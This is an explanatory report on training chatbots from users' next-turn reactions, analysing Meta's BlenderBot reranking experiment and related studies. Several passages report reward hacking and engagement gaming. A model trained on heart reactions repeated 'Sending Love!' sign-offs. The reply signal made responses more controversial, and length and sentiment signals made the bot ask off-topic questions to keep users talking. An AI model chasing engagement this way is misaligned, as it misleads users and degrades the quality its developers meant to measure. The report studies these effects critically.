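# Users' Next Messages as Reward Signals for Deployed Chatbots

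## What a next-turn reaction is and why it is used as a reward

A next-turn reaction is what a person does immediately after a chatbot responds, either writing another message or leaving. Developers treat these reactions as evidence of how good the response was, and some use them to train later versions of the chatbot without asking anyone for a rating.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a vegetarian dinner that takes under twenty minutes and gets a recipe for stuffed peppers that bake for forty. They might reply "I said twenty minutes", which identifies the fault. They might retype the request with the time limit in capitals, which suggests the same fault without naming it. "Lovely, making it tonight" would suggest that the limit mattered less than it seemed to. A question about whether the peppers freeze well could show interest in the recipe or mean very little. If they don't reply, they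 may have given up in annoyance or started cooking.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) represents one such step as a triple (x, y, o). The context x is the conversation up to and including the user's latest request, y is the chatbot's response, and o is the user's next message. A longer conversation yields one triple for each response that got a reply, and these triples overlap because each context includes the earlier turns. If the person complains about the forty minutes and the chatbot suggests an omelette, the context for the omelette contains the original request, the peppers and the complaint. The last response in a conversation has no o. Some methods discard it, while others treat the lack of a reply as the reaction.

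### Explicit feedback and implicit signals

A thumbs up, a star rating or a reaction button is explicit feedback, because the user presses it to rate the response. An implicit signal is a measure of response quality that a developer infers from what the user would have done anyway, such as the length of the user's next message, its tone, its similarity to the previous request, or whether the user sends one at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the heart emoji that users can attach to a response from Meta's assistant an implicit signal, but it is explicit by this definition, because the user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart.

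Implicit signals are attractive mainly because people rarely press the rating buttons. The best public figures come from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, counted the ratings from its first three and a half months. Users liked 2.26% of the bot's 2.76 million messages and disliked about 2.2%, which leaves more than 95% unrated. Only 31% of users ever gave a thumbs up or down. Over the same period, users wrote 2.46 million messages, or 89 for every 100 from the bot. In a conversation that alternates between two speakers, every response except the last gets a reply, and these conversations averaged nearly 23 messages.

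Ratings are sparser still in more recent products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant inside Google, and Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI messages receive a heart. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted only 65 explicit dislikes, but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Users rarely rate responses because doing so interrupts their work and does almost nothing to get the task done.

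These comparisons make implicit signals look somewhat better than they are, because a user's reply may not evaluate the response. About 83% of the user turns in the Google logs came after a response, so Nam and colleagues could score them for sentiment, but most were neutral. Roughly 7% of turns were negative and 1% were positive, which together is still about thirteen times the rate of thumbs ratings.

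Silence is harder to interpret than a reaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the example of a user copying a response, and writes the observed signal as Y = Y\* · T, where Y\* is 1 if the user liked the response and T is 1 if the user acted on that liking. A copy (Y = 1) therefore implies approval, but the absence of a copy implies very little, because either factor could be zero. A developer who labels every uncopied response "bad" will mislabel many good ones. Likewise, the absence of a complaint implies little about whether the user was satisfied, because many dissatisfied people don't complain.

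Next-turn reactions also give the developer the opinions of actual users. Paid annotators judge responses to conversations they have no stake in, following somebody else's guidelines. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the chatbot was put on a public website partly because data from paid crowdworkers is hard to scale up and may not reflect the interests of organic users, meaning people who use a system for their own purposes. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), which reports the field's central experiment, on the BlenderBot logs, adds that organic users are the closest available match to the people a future version will serve, and that their reactions can be used without paying for annotation.

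### From a reaction to a trained model

Developers usually train chatbots on human opinion through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a context x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

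Next-turn reactions replace the human preferences in the middle step. A developer computes a label from each next-turn message o in old conversations (for example, 1 if the user wrote at least twenty words and 0 otherwise) and trains a classifier to predict that label from x and y. The classifier cannot take o as an input because the user has not yet reacted when the chatbot has to respond.

The simplest use of such a classifier is sample-and-rerank. The chatbot generates several candidate responses, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Pang and colleagues generated 20 candidates each time. The method leaves the chatbot unchanged, so it can only pick from responses the chatbot would sometimes have produced anyway, and it requires more computation for every message.

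Conventional RLHF relies mostly on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same context with one marked better. People's choices are commonly assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))), where r(x, y) is the score for response y in context x. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap makes the choice nearly certain. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with both measured against their probabilities under the original model.

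DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same context, with one response preferred over the other. In an ordinary chat, the user sees only one response and reacts to that one alone. Anyone who wants to use DPO therefore has to find or generate a second response to the same context and argue that the user would have ranked the two in the assumed order.

Researchers test whether training helped by showing judges responses from the old and new systems. They report a win rate, or how often the judges prefer one system's responses. Pang and colleagues subtract losses from wins, so a system that wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties the rest has a win rate of +10 points. Other studies report the 40% itself or count half the ties as wins, so win rates calculated in different ways can't be compared directly.

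The judge is often another language model, called an LLM judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Agreement can be lower on other tasks. On 200 pairs of social-chat responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the expert verdicts of Pang and colleagues 64.5% of the time, compared with 86% for crowdworkers. Much newer models still have trouble predicting users' reactions. Hong and colleagues asked 26 of them to predict from the conversation whether real users had reacted well or badly, using equal numbers of good and bad reactions. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time but identified only 61.5% of the bad reactions.

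Reward hacking is a constant danger with these rewards. It happens when a model raises the measured reward in ways that don't serve what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose the developer of the recipe chatbot rewards it whenever the user replies. A recipe that leaves out the oven temperature will score well, because people will write back to ask for it. In a real case, Han and colleagues trained a model to attract heart reactions and found that putting too much weight on hearts made it repeat sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!"

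Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that reward hacking is hard to rule out in principle. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If the model can adopt any randomized policy, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a model can't learn anything from a constant reward. The theorem doesn't establish how much damage a given signal does in practice, which depends on the signal and on how hard the developer optimizes for it.

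### The public conversations

Companies seldom release their chat logs, so most published studies of reactions draw on three public collections.

| | BlenderBot 3 release | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | From August 2022 | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | Over 353,000 | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Users | US adults | 204,736 IP addresses | 210,479 IP addresses |
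| Chatbots | Mostly BlenderBot 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 25 models, most often Vicuna |
| Main use | Social conversation | Help with writing | Trying out models, often on coding |
| Responses with a next message | About 89% | About 61% | About 50% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts of messages and turns (for BlenderBot 3, those up to mid-November 2022). The argument from coverage is stronger for long social chats, where almost every response gets a reply, than for conversations where people come with a single question, because a large share of those responses are the last and get no reply.

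BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot for open-ended conversation that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Its users were adults in the United States who used it on a public website, knew it was a research prototype, and had agreed to terms that allowed their conversations to be released. Many wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive, and a sizeable minority tried to provoke the bot. The released data contains about six million messages.

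Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected *WildChat* (2024) by offering free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who consented to share the transcripts. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for creative writing or other help with a text, 13.6% with a request for analysis or an explanation of a decision, and 6.7% with a coding task. Only about 41% of conversations went beyond one exchange. A later release contains 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic late in that data and ends its analysis at September 2024 to avoid most of them.

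The conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) came from a free website where visitors could talk to one model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models of their choice. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, therefore treat the collection as a record of people evaluating models, and WildChat as closer to everyday needs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions. That description is probably too simple, since about half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, which belongs to the model family the site offered by default. Still, whether users were evaluating models affects how their reactions should be interpreted. Someone testing a chatbot may rephrase a question out of curiosity, and someone with two models on screen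 is reacting to two responses at once.

Despite these differences, recognizable feedback is about equally common in the two newer collections. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes an automatic search of the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange in each collection. The search found feedback in 485 conversations from WildChat and 454 from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

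### What a signal has to show

For every signal that a developer might read from o, we can ask whether the signal agrees with human judgments of quality and what else a model learns when developers optimize it for that signal.

Implicit signals are naturally judged by their agreement with explicit feedback, which is itself less reliable than one might expect. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each BlenderBot message and compared the majority view with users' thumbs ratings. The majority approved of 89.7% of the messages that users had liked and 82.5% of those with no thumbs rating, a modest difference. They also approved of 53.2% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical. An implicit signal can therefore be quite noisy and still compare reasonably well with the feedback buttons it would replace.

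Researchers disagree about whether this signal is good enough to train on. The reward models in *WildReward* (2026), trained on reactions in real conversations, equaled or beat conventional ones trained on annotated preference pairs, including some many times their size. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of users' negative feedback helped on short test questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

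Even if a signal agrees with human judgments, optimizing for it may not improve the chatbot. Researchers measure agreement on the old model's responses, but optimization pushes the new model toward whatever scores highest, including kinds of responses that were rare in the logs. In the BlenderBot experiment, Pang and colleagues found that some signals improved the chatbot according to human judges, but that signals favoring longer conversations also tended to make it more controversial or unfriendly.

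## How Meta turned BlenderBot users' replies into a scoring model

Pang and colleagues used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot and 3.1 million from users, all sent between August 2022 and January 2023. They labeled each of the bot's messages good or bad according to what the user did next, rather than using the thumbs ratings. They then trained a classifier to predict those labels and used it to choose among several possible responses.

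### The labeling rules

Pang and colleagues used six rules throughout the experiment and trained a separate classifier for each. Each rule labels a bot message 1 if the user's next message meets the condition below, and 0 otherwise.

| Signal | Condition for a label of 1 |
|---|---|
| Replied | The user sends another message |
| Length (k = 5) | The next message has at least 5 words |
| Length (k = 20) | The next message has at least 20 words |
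| Non-negative sentiment and length | It is positive or neutral and has at least 5 words |
| Positive sentiment and length | It is positive and has at least 5 words |
| Joy and length | It expresses joy and has at least 5 words |

If the bot has the last word in a conversation, that message gets a 0 under every rule.

The "replied" rule is based on the assumption that people tend to leave after a poor response, and the length rules on the assumption that people write less when they aren't enjoying a conversation. User messages in these logs averaged about ten words, so a threshold of 5 excludes only very short replies, while a threshold of 20 requires a message about twice the usual length. Pang and colleagues call all of these signals coarse proxies and note that a long message may be a tirade against the bot.

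The sentiment labels came from a classifier in *TweetNLP* (Camacho-Collados, Rezaee et al., 2022). It was built to label tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and it classifies each user reply without the bot message that came before it. It may label "Oh, what a brilliant answer" as positive even when the user is being sarcastic. TweetNLP also includes an irony detector, but the labeling rules don't use it.

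The joy labels came from Hartmann's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base* (2022), which classifies text as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. It was trained on tweets, Reddit comments, students' descriptions of their own feelings and television dialogue. It was right 66% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each category, compared with 14% for guessing. Telling joy from everything else is easier than choosing among seven categories, so the joy labels are probably more accurate than that, but some will still be wrong.

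Pang and colleagues added the five-word minimum to the sentiment and joy rules because both classifiers struggled with very short messages, and because such messages probably meant that the user didn't want to engage, however cheerful the wording. As a result, these labels partly measure length. A classifier could predict the joy label moderately well just by recognizing when a user is likely to write fewer than five words.

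### One conversation under every rule

Suppose the bot opens by asking what the user did at the weekend, and the user writes, "Took my daughter to the beach and we found a huge crab!" The bot asks how big it was, and the user answers, "Enormous, haha!" The bot then asks whether the user has children, and the user replies, "I told you about my daughter two minutes ago, and now you ask if I have kids? This is a ridiculous waste of time." The bot apologizes and asks what happened to the crab, and the user writes, "We put it back in the water and watched it walk away." The bot says that was kind and wishes them both a good evening, and the user closes the page.

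The labels below assume that the sentiment and emotion classifiers interpret each message as most people would.

| Bot's message | User's reaction | Replied | 5+ words | 20+ words | Non-negative, 5+ words | Positive, 5+ words | Joy, 5+ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the weekend | 12 words, joyful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks about the crab's size | 2 words, joyful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
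| Asks about children | 24 words, angry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apologizes, asks about the crab | 12 words, neutral | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Says goodbye | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the six rules separates the one bad message, the question about children, from the four reasonable ones. The question about children is the only message that passes the 20-word rule. The sentiment and joy rules mark it as bad, but they also mark down the question about the crab's size, which amused the user, because the user's answer was only two words long. The apology is good under one sentiment rule and bad under the other, and the friendly goodbye is bad under all six rules.

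The problem looks worse in a single conversation than it does across a large dataset. If tirades are rare, long replies may still tend to follow good messages, and a classifier can learn that tendency from millions of labels despite the exceptions. Systematic errors are more worrying because more data doesn't remove them. If goodbyes nearly always get a 0, for example, the classifier will learn to give them low scores.

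### Predicting a reaction that has not happened

Each classifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, which is small enough to train on a single graphics card in about three days. It takes the conversation so far and one message from the bot, but never the user's next message, and estimates the probability that the label is 1.

This makes the task hard even for a person. Someone who read the crab conversation only up to the question about children could guess that the question would annoy the user, who had just mentioned a daughter. They couldn't know whether the user would complain at length, answer "yes" or leave.

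Pang and colleagues measured accuracy on data with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, so guessing would be right half the time. About 89% of the bot's messages got a reply, so without this balancing, a "replied" classifier could be about 89% accurate just by always predicting a reply.

| Signal | Accuracy on balanced data | Used to choose responses |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 words | 76.1% | Yes |
| Replied | 67.8% | Yes |
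| Joy, at least 5 words | 67.5% | Yes |
| Positive, at least 5 words | 67.0% | Yes |
| At least 5 words | 62.4% | Yes |
| Non-negative, at least 5 words | 60.3% | Yes |
| Total words in all later user messages | 59.5% at best | No |
| Number of later user messages | 58.7% at best | No |
| Anger or disgust | About 55% | No |

The two signals based on more than the next message failed at every threshold that Pang and colleagues tried: 30, 50 and 100 words, and 2, 3, 5 and 10 messages. Keeping only longer conversations didn't help. In the crab conversation, a threshold of either 30 later words or two later messages labels the first three bot messages good and the last two bad. The question about children counts as good because the user stayed for a while afterward, and the apology counts as bad because the conversation was nearly over. These labels depend on later bot messages and on when the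 user happens to stop, so a classifier can't infer much about them from one response.

The failure on anger and disgust matters more, because a developer would particularly like to know which responses make people angry. Labeling errors may explain some of the difficulty. If a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, a classifier that predicted the true emotion 79% of the time would appear to be right only 67.5% of the time. The accuracies for sentiment and joy may therefore understate how well those classifiers work. The "replied" and length labels don't have this problem, because they involve no judgment about the user's mood.

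Xu and colleagues had trained a similar classifier on users' thumbs ratings, and it reached 80.7%. Their test was easier, since it included only messages on which three crowdworkers had agreed. The classifier also only had to predict whether a message was good, which depends much more on the message itself than a stranger's decision to write 20 words in reply does.

### Choosing among 20 responses

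Pang and colleagues applied sample-and-rerank to a version of BlenderBot with about 3 billion parameters, using the classifiers to score its responses. The classifiers had learned from users' reactions to a much larger version, the 175-billion-parameter model that ran on the public website.

For each conversation, the smaller model produced 20 candidate responses using a variant of top-p sampling. In the ordinary version, a model draws each next word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to p. Pang and colleagues used a variant that changes p as the response goes on, which earlier work had found to balance variety and factual accuracy well. After the user's message about the beach, for example, the candidates might include a question about the crab, a question about children and a remark about the weather. The 20-word classifier would pick the one it rated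 most likely to draw a long reply, and the joy classifier might pick a different one.

Choosing from 20 candidates might improve the responses whatever the criterion, so for comparison Pang and colleagues also chose the candidate to which the language model assigned the highest probability, using no information from users.

Meta's researchers preferred reranking to reinforcement learning because earlier studies had found that the two performed similarly. They also warned that reinforcement learning might need extra protection against reward hacking, given how imperfect the classifiers were. But reranking was slow, taking up to half an hour for 100 responses on eight graphics cards.

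*WildReward* criticizes the method because a binary classifier doesn't capture how responses rank, which limits it to choosing among candidates. This seems too strong, since choosing among candidates is itself a ranking task and the classifier's probabilities put all 20 candidates in order. But binary labels do discard information. Under the 20-word rule, a 19-word reply gets the same label as no reply, and a 20-word reply gets the same label as a page-long one. *WildReward* uses four ordered labels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

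### Why accuracy across conversations can mislead

The accuracies above measure how well the classifiers label messages from different conversations. A classifier can do this well and still fail at reranking, which requires telling apart several responses to the same context.

Suppose half of all users write at least 20 words in 80% of their replies, and the other half do so in only 20%. A classifier could identify the talkative users from their earlier messages, ignore the bot's response, and still be right 80% of the time, more often than any of the six real classifiers. But it would give all 20 candidate responses the same score, so the bot would be choosing among them at random.

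We can write a score as r(x, y) = c(x) + d(x, y), where c depends only on the context x and d changes with the response y. Since c adds the same amount to every candidate's score, only d affects which one ranks highest, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note in *Poolwise* (2026). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that a reward model is optimal for choosing among candidates if it orders every pair of responses to the same context correctly. Such a model can still compare different contexts badly.

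Conventional reward models learn by comparing the scores of two responses to the same context, so c, the part of the score that depends only on the context, cancels out. The BlenderBot classifiers learned from one reaction per context, so they could improve their accuracy by predicting c. The logs probably contain many clues to c, such as how much the user has written so far, which may be why the 20-word label was the easiest to predict.

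A model's scores can be much less accurate among responses to the same prompt than they are overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one, partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and often gave several responses the same one. The BlenderBot classifiers output finer-grained probabilities, so the 21% figure doesn't carry over to them, but the gap between the two correlations is still a reason for caution.

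Context-level information does help with other tasks. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models to learn only the differences between responses to the same prompt, and others to also match the average rating of those responses. The models that learned only differences were slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt. Those that also matched the averages were better at picking the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, as a developer does when filtering training data. In BlenderBot's logs, though, c would partly reflect how talkative a user is, so filtering on a length score would favor talkative users' conversations.

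Pang and colleagues' results show that their scores vary with the response. The joy classifier's average score rose from 0.486 for the baseline's responses to 0.766 for the chosen ones, and the 20-word classifier's rose from 0.332 to 0.708. A classifier that ignored the response would have produced no rise. But picking the highest of 20 scores raises the average even if the differences between them are pure noise, so the rise doesn't establish that users would have reacted differently.

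Scores from the "replied" classifier had the least room to rise, since baseline responses already averaged 0.957. The chosen responses averaged 0.999. Scores this close to 1 can still rank candidates correctly, but 0.999 is too high to believe as the probability of a reply. If every response had a 99.9% chance of getting a reply, the average conversation would contain about 1,000 messages from the bot, compared with about 12 in the logs. Picking the highest of 20 imperfect estimates favors the ones that are too high.

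Researchers can't use the logs to measure directly how well a classifier compares responses to the same context, because the website sent only one response each time. A partial check would be to train a second classifier on the context alone and see how much accuracy falls, but Pang and colleagues don't report one. Han and colleagues, who built a similar classifier at Meta to predict heart reactions, checked theirs another way. They averaged its scores for each of ten versions of a chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users gave hearts in live tests. Every version answered the same prompts, so differences in context don't affect the comparison. But averaging over 10,000 prompts also removes a lot of noise, so a classifier could pass this test and still be poor at choosing among 20 responses to one user.

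In the BlenderBot experiment, a classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to whether crowdworkers would prefer the responses it chose. The "replied" classifier was the second most accurate of the six, but crowdworkers liked its choices no better than the baseline's responses. They tended to prefer the choices of the least accurate classifier, which predicted non-negative sentiment. The "replied" classifier may have been bad at comparing responses to the same context. Or getting a reply may have little to do with quality, in which case a better classifier wouldn't have helped.

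## What each signal did to BlenderBot's responses

For five of the six signals, crowdworkers preferred the reranked responses to those of the baseline, the same model without reranking. Reranking also changed the bot's behavior. In the table, the net win rate is wins minus losses against the baseline, in percentage points, and the behavior columns show the share of responses with each property.

| Response chosen by | Net win rate | Reported significance | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic | Insincere | Seeks information | Average words |
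|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 19.7 |
| Model's own probability | +3.0 | No | 16.0% | 7.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 43.0% | 18.1 |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | p < 0.05 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 46.0% | 21.9 |
| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 | p < 0.05 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 49.0% | 19.4 |
| Non-negative, at least 5 words | +8.5 | p < 0.10 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 21.9 |
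| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | No | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% | 19.4 |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | No | 19.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 56.0% | 24.2 |
| Replied | −1.0 | No | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 47.5% | 20.2 |

Only the 20-word and joy signals beat the baseline at the 5% significance level. The clearest difference in behavior is between the "replied" signal, which raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5%, and the joy signal, which lowered it to 8.5%.

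### How people and GPT-3.5 judged the responses

Pang and colleagues showed crowdworkers a conversation and two possible next messages from the bot, one from the baseline and one chosen by reranking. They asked which was much better and told the workers to answer "tie" if the two were similarly good or bad. Five people judged each pair, and if no answer got three votes, the pair counted as a tie. About 10% of the questions had an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded all ratings from workers who missed too many of those.

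Ties were common. Responses chosen using the best signal, the 20-word signal, won 43% of comparisons, lost 31% and tied 26%.

The researchers had hoped to use GPT-3.5 as a cheaper judge, but it agreed with their own verdicts on only 64.5% of pairs, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers. It picked the opposite winner in 14% of pairs, compared with 6.5% for the crowdworkers. Half of GPT-3.5's mismatches were pairs where it picked a winner and the researchers saw a tie.

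GPT-3.5's verdicts were closer to the crowdworkers' on average than individually, since individual errors partly cancel out. Like them, it ranked "replied" last and gave the 20-word signal a 12-point lead. But it gave non-negative sentiment a 19-point lead, while the crowdworkers gave it 8.5, so a developer who relied on GPT-3.5 would have chosen a different signal as the best.

GPT-3.5 made all the judgments behind the behavior columns. For each response, it answered separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bot was unfriendly or confrontational. Pang and colleagues considered these questions easier than choosing the better of two responses, and GPT-3.5 matched human answers more than 90% of the time on 50 randomly selected examples.

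### How firm the preferences are

Pang and colleagues collected 100 comparisons for each signal, then another 100 for the four with a large enough lead (the 20-word, joy and two sentiment signals). This saved money, but it slightly favors those four, because a signal that was lucky in the first 100 comparisons was more likely to get a second 100. The results for "replied" and the 5-word signal are especially uncertain, because with only 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a net win rate is about 16 points either way.

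Even with 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 or 12 points. The 20-word signal's lead could plausibly be from almost nothing to 24 points, and its 2.5-point advantage over joy means very little. A simple two-sided test on the published totals, ignoring ties, gives a p-value just under 0.05 for the 20-word signal and about 0.09 for joy. Pang and colleagues report both as below 0.05 using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They might have got a lower value for joy by running a one-sided test or by testing the five individual votes, but the evidence for joy is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

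*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found another problem with studies of this size. Most experiments with human raters are too small to detect small differences between models, and their significant results tend to exaggerate the true difference. Suppose a signal's true lead is 6 points and 140 of 200 comparisons produce a winner. The measured lead would have to reach about 12 points, twice the true lead, to be significant, and that would happen only about one time in six.

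It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from users' reactions. Choosing responses by the model's own probability, which ignores those reactions, beat the baseline by 3 points. Pang and colleagues compared this method directly with their two strongest signals. The 20-word signal won 37% of those comparisons and lost 29.5%, while joy won 33% and lost 29%. Both leads are small enough that they could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that reranking can improve responses than that users' reactions caused the improvement.

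### Controversial and unfriendly responses

Pang and colleagues suggest that the "replied" signal favored controversial responses because such responses provoke people into answering. A user who would ignore a bland remark about local politics might well reply to a claim that their mayor is a crook. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since no users replied to the reranked responses.

The logs contain little evidence for another possible explanation, that people who came to provoke the bot drew controversial responses from it and also stayed longer. This would have taught the classifier to associate controversy with replies. Xu and colleagues divided conversations by whether a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of messages. By their counts, both groups had about 89 user messages for every 100 from the bot.

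The controversy figures have considerable sampling error. If GPT-3.5 labeled 200 responses for each signal, which fits the half-point steps in the published percentages, it found 34 controversial responses from the baseline, 49 from "replied" and 17 from joy. The standard error of the difference between two independent shares p₁ and p₂, each from n responses, is √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n], and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

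| Comparison | Difference in controversial responses | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| "Replied" minus baseline | +7.5 points | ±7.9 |
| Joy minus baseline | −8.5 points | ±6.5 |
| "Replied" minus joy | +16.0 points | ±7.1 |

Choosing "replied" or joy as the signal very probably affects how controversial the bot is, and joy probably made it less controversial than the baseline. The evidence that "replied" made it more controversial than the baseline is borderline. These margins of error may be somewhat too wide if every version answered the same 200 conversations, because differences between conversations would partly cancel out.

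Pang and colleagues conclude that optimizing for conversation length can make responses more controversial or unfriendly. This describes the "replied" results fairly, but each of the two length signals mainly increased only one of these traits. The 20-word signal left controversy at 17% and raised unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5%, or seven more responses in 200. The 5-word signal produced four more controversial responses than the baseline and one more unfriendly one. These changes are all well within sampling error.

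The sentiment and joy signals each reduced unfriendly responses to 6%. Choosing responses by probability reduced them to 7%, so much of the improvement may have come from avoiding unusual responses rather than from information about users' moods. That explanation doesn't work for controversial responses, which choosing by probability reduced by only one percentage point.

Pang and colleagues caution that discouraging controversial messages could prevent serious discussion, such as sharing anger about social injustice or talking about something bad that has happened. They also warn that encouraging controversy makes upsetting or harmful conversations more likely. Rewarding joy could also lead the bot to avoid serious topics. If someone writes that their landlord is evicting them, asking what happened is less likely to get a joyful answer than changing the subject to holidays. Pang and colleagues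 didn't measure how often this happened.

### More questions and slightly longer responses

The length signals reward long messages from the user, which can follow short messages from the bot. The bot's average response grew most under the 5-word signal, from 19.7 words to 24.2. It grew to 21.9 words under the 20-word signal and shrank slightly, to 19.4, under joy and positive sentiment.

The bot's use of questions changed much more. GPT-3.5 labeled 32.5% of baseline responses as seeking information, which includes requests like "tell me more" as well as direct questions. The share rose under every signal, reaching 56% with the 5-word signal and 60% with non-negative sentiment. Asking a question is an easy way to get at least five words back, and answers to ordinary questions are usually neutral or positive. The responses may be longer partly because of the extra questions, since "What do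 you usually do at the beach?" adds eight words.

Some of this increase came from choosing responses by probability, which uses no information from users. That alone raised the share of information-seeking responses to 43%, presumably because questions are common and predictable in social conversation. The share was 17 points higher than that with the non-negative sentiment signal, but no higher with the positive sentiment signal.

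The extra questions weren't always relevant. The share of responses that both sought information and went off-topic rose from 3% at baseline to 8% under the 5-word, non-negative and joy signals. Pang and colleagues suggest that the model may ask slightly irrelevant questions to keep the user engaged. For example, if a user says they put a crab back in the water, a question about their favorite television show can probably still get a pleasant five-word answer.

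Crowdworkers may have liked the questions. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019), crowdworkers made small talk with a chatbot set to ask questions at different rates. They found it most engaging when 65.7% of its messages contained a question, compared with 28.8% in conversations between people. Only 11.9% complained of too many questions when nearly every message had one. The crowdworkers had been told to get to know their partner, so See and colleagues warn that people might be less patient in real social conversations.

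Questions alone can't explain which BlenderBot signals won, though. "Replied" and the 20-word signal produced almost the same share of information-seeking responses (47.5% and 46%), but their net win rates differed by 13 points.

Later work at Meta also found that a reward based on users' reactions could change a chatbot's tone without making its responses longer. When Han and colleagues trained a model to attract heart reactions, its responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length changed only by −2% to +1%. They had checked beforehand that their reward model's scores were only weakly related to length.

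### How far to trust the behavior labels

Agreement of more than 90% is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 labels rare behaviors accurately. If about 9% of responses are unfriendly, a labeler that always answers "no" will be right about 91% of the time. A random sample of 50 would contain only four or five unfriendly responses and eight or nine controversial ones, too few to measure how often GPT-3.5 misses them.

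Labeling errors also distort the percentages. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected measured share as (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀). Here θ is the true share, q₁ is the probability that the labeler correctly labels a response that has the property, and q₀ is the probability that it correctly labels one that doesn't. For rare behaviors, false positives usually outnumber false negatives, which makes the measured share too high.

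Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3.5 caught 90% of controversial responses and correctly cleared 95% of the others. Solving the formula for θ gives these estimates:

| Response chosen by | Measured share controversial | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.0% | 14.1% |
| Replied | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | 8.5% | 4.1% |

With these error rates, joy would have cut controversial responses by about 70% rather than half. Errors that are equally likely for every signal shrink the measured differences, so correcting for them would widen the gap between "replied" and joy.

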